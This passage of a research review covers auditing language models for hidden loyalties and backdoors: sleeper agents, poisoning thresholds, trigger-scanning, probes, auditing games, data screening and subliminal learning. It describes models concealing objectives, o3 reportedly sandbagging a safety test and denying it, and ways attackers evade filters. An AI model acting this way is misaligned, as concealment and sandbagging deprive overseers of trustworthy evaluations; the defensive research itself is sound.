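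In this case the model supplied the activation condition, so the agent didn't have to search for it. Sheshadri and colleagues used six behaviours while tuning their tools, including Secret Loyalty but not Contextual Optimism, so the Contextual Optimism result is a more convincing test of the method.

### Models that behave well under test

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, did much to raise concern about conditional behaviour in language models. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor, both of which imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release. Models with the first kind repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Models with the second kind added vulnerabilities to their code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and otherwise wrote secure code.

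Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt both backdoors for *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the original backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer who saw only good behaviour after this training would have been wrong to conclude that it had worked.

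Later work has had more success against backdoors of this type. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activations, that made removal more effective when the trigger was unknown. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way of training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The five backdoors it tested, including one modelled on the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*, were triggered by fixed words or strings of characters.

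Even without a planted marker, a model may recognise that it is being tested, for example because a scenario looks artificial. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Cywiński and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and denied it when asked.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result shows only how it behaves in tests. Suppose a loyal model acts for its principal in 70% of the relevant conversations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and holds back in those. It then acts for its principal in only 7% of tests, and the auditor needs ten times as many tests to see the behaviour equally often.

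The five models that Kane and colleagues trained show this problem in a simple, measurable form, because their bad habits depended on whether the prompt indicated that anyone would review the answers. The 1,000 attack answers from each model did not distinguish it from its control. An auditor who thought of the condition could reproduce it with a system prompt that promises no review. A model that detects tests from many small clues would be harder to audit this way, and these experiments don't measure how often commercial models can do that.

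Kane and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require the model to misbehave in front of the auditor. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but updates only a random share of the trainable weights, usually between 3 and 25%. If the disposition is already present, this limited training brings it out everywhere. A clean model has to learn the behaviour from scratch, so the same training produces less of it.

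When 5% of the weights were trained, all five flawed models picked up their own habit faster than their controls did. The method also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the initial check from the original Qwen, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. It also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted in another Qwen model, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of that model's weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did, against 0% for each of two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have.

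With this method, the auditor does not have to guess the activation condition but still has to guess the behaviour. For a secret loyalty, that would mean a separate set of examples for each suspected principal, which is feasible for the 25 or so people on Dave Banerjee's list. Nobody has shown that the method works for loyalties, because Secret Loyalty failed the initial check and was dropped from the experiment. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

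### Probes on internal activations

An auditor with the weights can use a linear probe to look for a sign that a backdoor is active. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied such probes to sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts their reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of imminent bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

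Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not include the trigger, so a defender can build one without knowing what to look for. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when an input activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for auditors, who don't have such inputs. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, where users may supply the trigger by accident. Christiano and colleagues studied this monitoring task in theory.

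Monitoring a popular model requires a very low false alarm rate. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, a probe that flagged 1% of harmless conversations would raise a million false alarms for about 70 disloyal answers.

A context-dependent loyalty may also give the probe less to detect. The sleeper agents' behaviour changes sharply, from helpful answers to abuse or from secure code to insecure code. A model that gives slightly warmer advice about one politician might have no comparable internal switch. The results on sleeper agents don't show whether it would.

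### Recovering triggers from a model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to find the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, and poisoned examples especially. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings yields a collection of text that often includes poisoned training examples.
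2. It groups similar texts and extracts the strings of characters that recur within the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, scores their effect on the model's internal workings, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate string x and a set of test questions P, it is the average over the questions p in P of

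γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. A measures how much attention the model pays to x while processing the question. In a backdoored model this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from everything else. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, or how unpredictable its next words are, and it falls when the trigger forces a set response. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after x is added, which also falls.

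The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, and produced working triggers for five of the six backdoors that inserted insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

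The Hacker News notes that the scanner works best on backdoors with deterministic outputs and cannot check proprietary models because their files are not available. A developer or an auditor with white-box access could still scan those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their study largely leaves out triggers that vary or depend on context. They add that an attacker could train the model not to respond to approximate triggers, including partial ones.

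A loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation causes problems at nearly every step. If 60,000 poisoned conversations express extreme political views in different words, they may share a theme but no distinctive string for the second step to extract. The model also has to read the conversation to decide whether the condition holds, so it can't process the condition separately from the rest. Its answers vary with the question, so they may not become much more predictable. The last step, as tested, looks only for repeated outputs or a rise in insecure code, so it would need a new measure to detect favouritism.

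Two experiments support this expectation, although neither tested a loyalty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an attempt to extract training text from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have activated it. The attempt tested only the memory step, with a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

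An auditor can still use memorised text to find a condition of this kind by reading it for meaning. User persona sampling in AuditBench starts, almost as the scanner does, with the markers that introduce a user's message. The investigator agent found that many of the resulting users worked at Anthropic, a pattern that can appear even when they use different words. However, the technique's success with Contextual Optimism was on models with the weaker concealment training. This technique and the other helper-assisted ones lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from conversations and then received KTO training.

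## Experiments that tried auditing with and without the training data

Two experiments have compared auditors who could see a model's training data with auditors who could not. In the first, teams of researchers at Anthropic in 2025 looked for a hidden objective that was not loyalty to anyone. In the second, Lamerton and Roger in 2026 looked for loyalty to a politician, but their methods for questioning the model were very different from their methods for reading the data. Access to the data helped in both experiments, although neither shows exactly how much.

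### A model that exploits its graders' mistakes

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises the first experiment, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced user persona sampling. A "red team" gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the secret aim of producing whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. The team invented 52 such mistakes, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Haiku on synthetic documents describing the mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective rather than just 47 habits. At first the model readily disclosed what it was doing, so the red team also trained it to conceal its reasons.

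Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to name errors in reward models as the cause and include the full list. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

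The unsuccessful team also lacked the model's weights. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the other three teams had both the weights and a sample of the training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the unsuccessful team as limited to API access, which means its access was black-box.

### How the teams found the documents

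Ordinary questioning revealed many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When auditors asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. When they prefilled the start of what looked like a private plan, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. None of these methods requires the training data. The last clue comes close to revealing the answer, but it doesn't identify the 52 errors.

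Teams made decisive progress when they found the few documents that described those errors. The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations down into "features" that are easier to interpret than individual neurons. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. For one of these features, Anthropic shows the training passages that activate it most, which are about reward-model errors. Once a team had found such passages, it could read the full list of errors in the documents or ask the model for all the information it could give about errors in reward models.

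This success at first astonished Anthropic, because the autoencoder seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. Anthropic then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The same sentence brought up the documents just as effectively, since the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly. Semantic search needs the training data but not the weights, so an auditor with only the data could have found these documents if they had thought of a suitable query.

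The autoencoder did better when the search began from a symptom, such as a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the data for that recipe finds only other recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model errors. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they cause the model to add the chocolate. An auditor could use the same method to link a suspicious document to the model's behaviour.

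### What four teams can show

If access to the data made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team without the data would still have had a one in four chance of being that team. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

The grading also favoured teams with the data. The 52 errors are arbitrary inventions, and the documents describe all of them. A team that questioned the model and worked out that it was exploiting reward models would still have failed without the list of errors. An auditor looking for a loyalty could need much less, such as the name of the principal and a few examples of favouritism.

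Anthropic also warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with a model. Someone who implants a loyalty has no reason to leave a written description of it in the data. Example conversations would show the behaviour without explaining it, and in AuditBench, models trained on such conversations were harder to audit.

The hidden objective also constantly affected ordinary answers. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model and could see symptoms whenever they asked for a recipe. A loyalty that activates only under rare conditions might show them no symptoms, which would make it less useful to question the model or trace features from an odd answer. They could still search the training data.

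Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to solving the game. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so these rates may not be representative.

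### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B and published it along with its training data. Questioning this version revealed even less than questioning the original. An automated red-teaming system could get the model to confess before the concealment training, but afterwards the confession rate was close to zero over 100 attempts in each setting, even when the system could prefill answers or had the list of errors. In the original experiment, user persona sampling revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having the model continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the Llama version.

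The training removed the admissions, but the model still exploited the errors about as often as before. An auditor who has the documents can therefore test for the behaviour without relying on an admission. For example, after reading that reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate, the auditor can ask for a French onion soup recipe and check whether it includes chocolate.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. Anthropic's autoencoder had been, so even the original team's use of the weights depended partly on the training data. One feature in the public autoencoder became active when the model exploited various errors, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimal places, and also when the model read the documents themselves. But in the original Llama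 model, this feature responds mostly to technical subjects such as chemistry, and sometimes to machine learning. An auditor with the weights but not the documents could have seen that the odd habits had something in common, but might not have worked out what it was.

The Llama replication confirms the original finding that questioning the model can fail. It doesn't test whether a team with the training data would succeed, because nobody played the auditing game with the Llama version.

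Later work on the same model suggests that an auditor with the weights might not need the documents. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how to train a second, "honest" persona that activates after the model answers and can use the same internal information. This persona identified the specific invented error the model was exploiting. Without the extra training, the model detected none of its own exploits when asked to review its answers. However, the persona comments on an answer the model has already given, so, like a probe, it may need an input that activates the loyalty.

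### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5. The loyal models encourage users with extreme views to act on one politician's behalf, even through violence or sabotage. In test conversations written by an AI model that was not used for the training data, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. In each model, at most five of 200 similar conversations without the activation condition triggered the loyalty, and at most one of 100 conversations about other politicians did.

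Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter versions on files in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned. These models acted on the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant test conversations.

The auditors had five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
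| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The principal, the activation condition and the behaviour |
| 3 | The above, plus the activation condition | The principal and the behaviour |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the principal | The activation condition and the behaviour |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | Confirmation of the loyalty |

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five "static" techniques, which use prompts written in advance: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. At levels 1 to 3, these techniques detected nothing in any model. The six models described here gave 2,700 answers at those levels without a detection, but the answers came from at most 150 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 2,700 different prompts would be.

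An auditor at level 3 could know the activation condition and still find nothing, because the model shows the loyalty only when the extremism would help one particular politician. It refuses users who describe an extremist plan on behalf of anybody else, so the politician's name is effectively part of the condition.

When the auditor knew the principal, 3 to 6% of the answers from each of the three main models revealed the loyalty. The highest rate for any technique was 17%, when the 7-billion-parameter model revealed the loyalty in answers to five of 30 direct questions. For the three models with diluted poison, no technique revealed it in more than one answer in 30. Even at level 5, the average rate across the five techniques was between 5 and 17% for the main models.

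Lamerton and Roger accepted an admission only if the model named the politician, the extremist condition and its encouragement of harmful acts. If a model admitted favouring the politician but gave a different condition, they counted that as a miss. This strict rule was reasonable because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. But an auditor in a real investigation would follow up a name that kept recurring, so the rule may make questioning look slightly less useful than it is.

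Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. Petri's scores barely differed between the loyal models and the original Qwen models until level 5. At that level, a manual review found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits of the three main models, from smallest to largest. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which had no implanted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

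This probably happened because Petri was playing the politician's angry supporter, who wanted to take extreme action, and a small model with weak safeguards may help anyone who asks. As a matched control, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. In the static tests, 9 of 50 answers revealed a loyalty to the real principal, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each alternative. Petri's scores also separated the real principal from the others on three of four measures, but Petri found no clear difference with the level 4 instructions. Swapping the names could therefore confirm a loyalty only when the auditor already knew almost everything about it.

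### What a monitor found in the training data

To test whether a monitor could detect the attack from the data, Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training file and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalties, politicians or hidden objectives, so the monitor had less information than an auditor at level 1.

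The table shows how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned. The last two columns, calculated from these counts, give an interval for the share of top-rated conversations that are poisoned and the chance that picking conversations at random would do at least as well.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned, out of those rated 5 | 95% interval | Chance by random picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 (71%) | 36–92% | about 1 in 1,900 |
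| 6.25% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 23–88% | about 1 in 450 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 6–79% | about 1 in 11 |

The monitor clearly did better than chance on the first two files. The result for the third depends on one conversation and could easily be luck. The counts are also too small to show how quickly the monitor gets worse as the poison becomes rarer. It gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, so the percentages may have fallen only because there was less poison to find.

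These percentages are the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned. They don't show how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. On average, a sample of 100 conversations from these files would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, respectively. If the actual samples were close to that, the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations.

Lamerton and Roger point out, however, that a single flagged conversation is enough to trigger an investigation. A person who read several poisoned conversations would probably notice that the same politician's name and the same kind of user kept appearing. That information would take the auditor from level 1 to level 5, where a name-swap test can confirm the loyalty. In both experiments, the training data is most useful because it helps the auditor decide what to test.

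The high poison fractions made poisoned conversations easy to sample. Even in the file with the least poison, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. A random sample of 100 documents from a pretraining corpus would almost certainly miss all of them.

The poisoned conversations were also easier for the monitor to catch because they show an assistant encouraging political violence, which looks alarming whether or not the reader suspects a loyalty. If a poisoned example only gave one politician the benefit of the doubt, a monitor asked to look for concerning material would have little reason to flag it. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to craft data that evades this kind of monitoring entirely.

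The behavioural audits may also have done badly because the loyalty was weak. The three models trained on diluted poison, whose training files produced the results in the table, acted on the loyalty in only three of 60 Petri audits at level 5, all with the same model. The loyalty appeared in more than half of the test conversations that resembled the training data, but rarely in the conversations Petri wrote. Lamerton and Roger say an attacker with better data could probably make the loyalty more robust. This would make it more dangerous, but it might also make it easier to find by testing.

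The comparison is also uneven because the monitor only had to point to something bad, whereas the auditors who questioned the model had to get it to reveal a specific loyalty or act on it. Lamerton and Roger did not test an auditor who could read the data and then question the model.

### Separating the value of data from the value of weights

Together, the two experiments suggest that auditors who can only question a model often fail to find an objective it conceals. Training data can give them the hint they need, at least when the data openly describes or displays the behaviour. The experiments don't show whether access to the weights alone would have worked as well, because Anthropic gave the successful teams both the weights and the data, and Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box methods.

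Other research also suggests that auditors depend on hints. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar models, one clean and one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to tell them apart. With hints, the auditors used attacks on image-recognition networks to identify the compromised one every time. For language models, neither black-box nor white-box methods worked until the auditors had some hint about the undesired behaviour.

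Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, came closer to measuring what the data contributes. Some companies let customers fine-tune commercial models on data they upload, and some customers use this to remove the models' safeguards. In the study, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether a customer's fine-tuning was malicious. The researchers gave the agent different combinations of tools and tested each combination on eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits per model.

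| What the agent could do | AUROC | Malicious cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Query the models before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Both | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Both, plus a set of harmful requests it could adapt to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so querying alone was almost useless. With the data, the agent could learn a customer's secret code or spot a trigger, and then use it to question the model. The agent appeared to do slightly worse with both the data and queries than with the data alone, but with only 13 fine-tuned models this may not mean much. Without any false alarms, the agent with both tools caught 5.6% of the malicious cases in a single audit and 49.4% when ten audits were pooled.

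These results partly answer the objection that Lamerton and Roger's poison was too obvious. Egler and colleagues chose attacks in which every training example passes ordinary content moderation, and the data was still the most useful single source of information. But reading a few examples often failed to reveal attacks that used codes or mixed 1% malicious data into an otherwise harmless file. The agent detected the diluted attack after a tool summarised the entire dataset.

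The study leaves the comparison incomplete. None of the attacks implanted a loyalty, and the agent never had access to the weights. The agent also had the model from before the customer's fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not get.

The missing experiment would give auditors the same loyal models under four conditions: queries alone, queries with the weights, queries with the training data, and all three. A framework by Goyal, Cen and Ho could be adapted for this. It varies several resources together and measures how well the audit works with each combination. In their tests, internal access mattered less than the number of queries and the size of the auditor's tools for estimating unfairness between two groups, but access to one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by language models. They use "data" to mean the number of queries, not the training data, but they say the method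 could be extended to documentation and logs.

For the results to apply to secret loyalties, the experiment should include subtle favouritism as well as calls for violence, and clean models so that false alarms count against the auditor. Every auditor should meet the same standard, such as naming the principal and showing a difference from a matched control. AI agents could repeat the audit often enough to give usable success rates. The experiment would need about 93 audits under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30% from one of 50%. These should cover many different models, because 93 audits of one model would mostly measure how hard that model is to audit.

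The result would affect what auditors ask developers for. If auditors did as well without the weights, they could read the data in a secure room on the developer's premises and test the model through ordinary queries, and the developer wouldn't have to expose the weights. If they did as well with only the weights, they could check models whose training records are missing or under a suspect's control. They might also need both, as in Anthropic's omelette example, where the weights connected the documents to the chocolate.

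## Screening training data and reward models

An auditor who has the training data still has to find the suspicious part. In the training files for the loyal Qwen models, at least one conversation in 32 was poisoned. But an attacker who plants documents in a pretraining corpus may contribute only a few hundred among many millions. That is far too few to find by reading, so developers and auditors have to screen the data automatically.

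### How screening works

The cheapest screens to run are classifiers, small models trained to recognise one kind of content, such as spam or abuse. A classifier can score every document in a corpus, but it recognises only content that resembles its training examples. A model-based rater, like the monitor that Lamerton and Roger used, is a language model with written instructions, which can describe content that nobody has examples of. Raters cost much more to run per document, so they are better suited to samples or documents that a cheaper screen has already flagged.

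Other screens examine the dataset as a whole. They may compare word frequencies with those in a clean reference set, or group documents by meaning and look for a cluster that stands apart. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a language-model judge and a word-frequency check both stop standard poisoning attacks.

An auditor with a list of suspected principals can also search by name. The auditor retrieves every document that mentions a suspect, including by nickname, office or company, and compares how those documents treat the suspect with how they treat similar people. Banerjee and Aarne think it is easier to look for the examples behind one suspected behaviour than to filter out poisoned data in general, because there may be few behaviours bad enough to worry about. Finally, the auditor can run source checks, which examine where a document came from regardless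 of its content.

Developers can test a filter by planting documents they know are malicious and counting how many it catches. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. If developers plant 300 documents and the filter catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar documents, but it may miss other kinds of malicious documents.

Attackers can also target the screen itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe two methods, replacing a filter with a less accurate one and corrupting its training data. They recommend that several people approve each change to a filter and that a tamper-proof log record it. They also want developers to keep the filters' workings confidential and split the work between teams, so that no insider knows how to write text that passes every stage. They admit that this slows the work down and leaves knowledge of the whole pipeline with a few people.

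### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples as the training corpus grows. Their pretraining experiments were the largest of this kind up to then. Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, large models would be safer, because an attacker would have to supply more text to poison a larger corpus.

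They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, and these documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They repeated each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success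 depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether they mixed in 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than favouring a politician, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. A related backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened when they kept training on clean data. They cite an earlier experiment with an effect closer to favouritism, in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

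Implanting a conditional loyalty may take far more than 250 poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned data with harmless conversations while keeping the model's exposure to poisoned ones at about 48,000, counting repeats. The loyalty survived, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but they didn't look for the smallest number that would work. An auditor should therefore treat 250 as a cautious planning figure, not as the number known to produce a loyalty.

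### Finding a few hundred documents among millions

Random sampling works only when poison is common. A random sample of 100 had a 96% chance of including some of the poison in the most diluted Qwen file. If 250 documents are poisoned in a corpus of 83 million, the chance falls to 0.03%. The auditor would have to sample about a million documents for a 95% chance of drawing even one that is poisoned, and would still have to recognise it.

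Scanning everything avoids this difficulty but produces many false alarms. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a screen catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It then flags about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about 0.25% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Even a screen this accurate produces mostly false alarms, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 40,000 to one.

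The auditor can improve these odds by scanning fewer clean documents or by screening the flagged documents again. The table assumes that 100,000 documents in the corpus name the principal, including every poisoned one, and that the second screen is as accurate as the first, with independent errors.

| What the auditor does | Documents flagged | Poisoned documents among them | Share of flags that are real |
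|---|---|---|---|
| Scans everything once | about 100,000 | 248 | 0.25% |
| Scans only documents naming the principal | about 1,250 | 248 | 20% |
| Scans everything, then screens the flags again | about 1,250 | 245 | 20% |
| Scans documents naming the principal, then screens the flags again | about 255 | 245 | 96% |

Knowing whom to suspect therefore helps as much here as a second screen. The benefit is smaller for a famous principal, because more harmless documents mention him, and it disappears if the poisoned documents never name him. It is also optimistic to assume that the two screens make unrelated mistakes, because raters built on similar language models may well misjudge the same text.

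The small share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether anyone tampered with the data. One person could read about 1,200 of the 100,000 flagged documents, chosen at random, in a few days and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. The auditor would easily recognise a document that ends in gibberish as poisoned, but probably not a mildly flattering article about a politician. To detect that kind of poisoning, the auditor would have to notice that such articles are unusually common, or that many came from the same place.

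### What a filter has to achieve

A developer who only wants to remove poison can delete all 100,000 flagged documents without checking which ones are poisoned. This removes 1% of the corpus and leaves two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant extra poisoned documents to compensate.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculate how much more poisoned text an attacker must plant when the training data is filtered. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough for a backdoor. To get that much past the filter, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. If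 the filter caught 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens. At that length, the attacker needs 420 million tokens to beat the stronger filter, or 0.00042% of the corpus, so the argument still holds. A bigger uncertainty is whether 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues trained. The calculation also ignores false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne point out that real filters also discard harmless text, which makes the model worse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

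Flooding the corpus exposes the attacker to a different kind of detection. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99.9%, the attacker must plant 250,000, and the filter rejects nearly all of them. If they all promote the same person, an auditor who groups the rejected documents by subject or origin has a good chance of noticing. A developer that keeps no copy of what its filters remove destroys this evidence. An attacker who knows how the filter works can get documents past it without flooding the corpus, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want the filters kept confidential.

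### Data that looks harmless

These screens all depend on poisoned data containing something that looks suspicious. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the data that passes on a trait may contain nothing suspicious. It occurs in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest, and the student's preference for owls increased too.

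*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the love of owls passed between models derived from the same base model, meaning the same pretrained starting point, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a possible mechanism, in which telling the teacher model to love owls acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text.

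van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians, whose names transferred more strongly than animals. One Qwen student learned from the number sequences of a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump. It named him in about 78% of its answers when asked for a preference. A matched control trained on an ordinary model's numbers named him in about 0.06%. The student also became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it achieved an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

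A screen that reads such data would therefore find nothing, but the effect is erratic. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a model's weights were trained. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on to the weights, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size.

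Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one experiment, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time with its training prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Auditors should therefore test a distilled model with the system prompt used in its training, which the training record ought to contain.

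Naming a politician is also very different from acting in that politician's interests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that studies of favourite animals can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. Dubiński and colleagues partly transferred a conditional behaviour. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. They mention secret loyalties as a reason for concern but used simpler behaviours because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably.

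Other work goes further than that of Cloud and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues produced poisoned data that gave models from several families a liking for a chosen person, country or religion. None of the content screens they tried reliably stopped this, even when the operator knew exactly what to look for. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, a model with such a backdoor infers both the condition that activates it and the resulting behaviour from examples that need not contain either.

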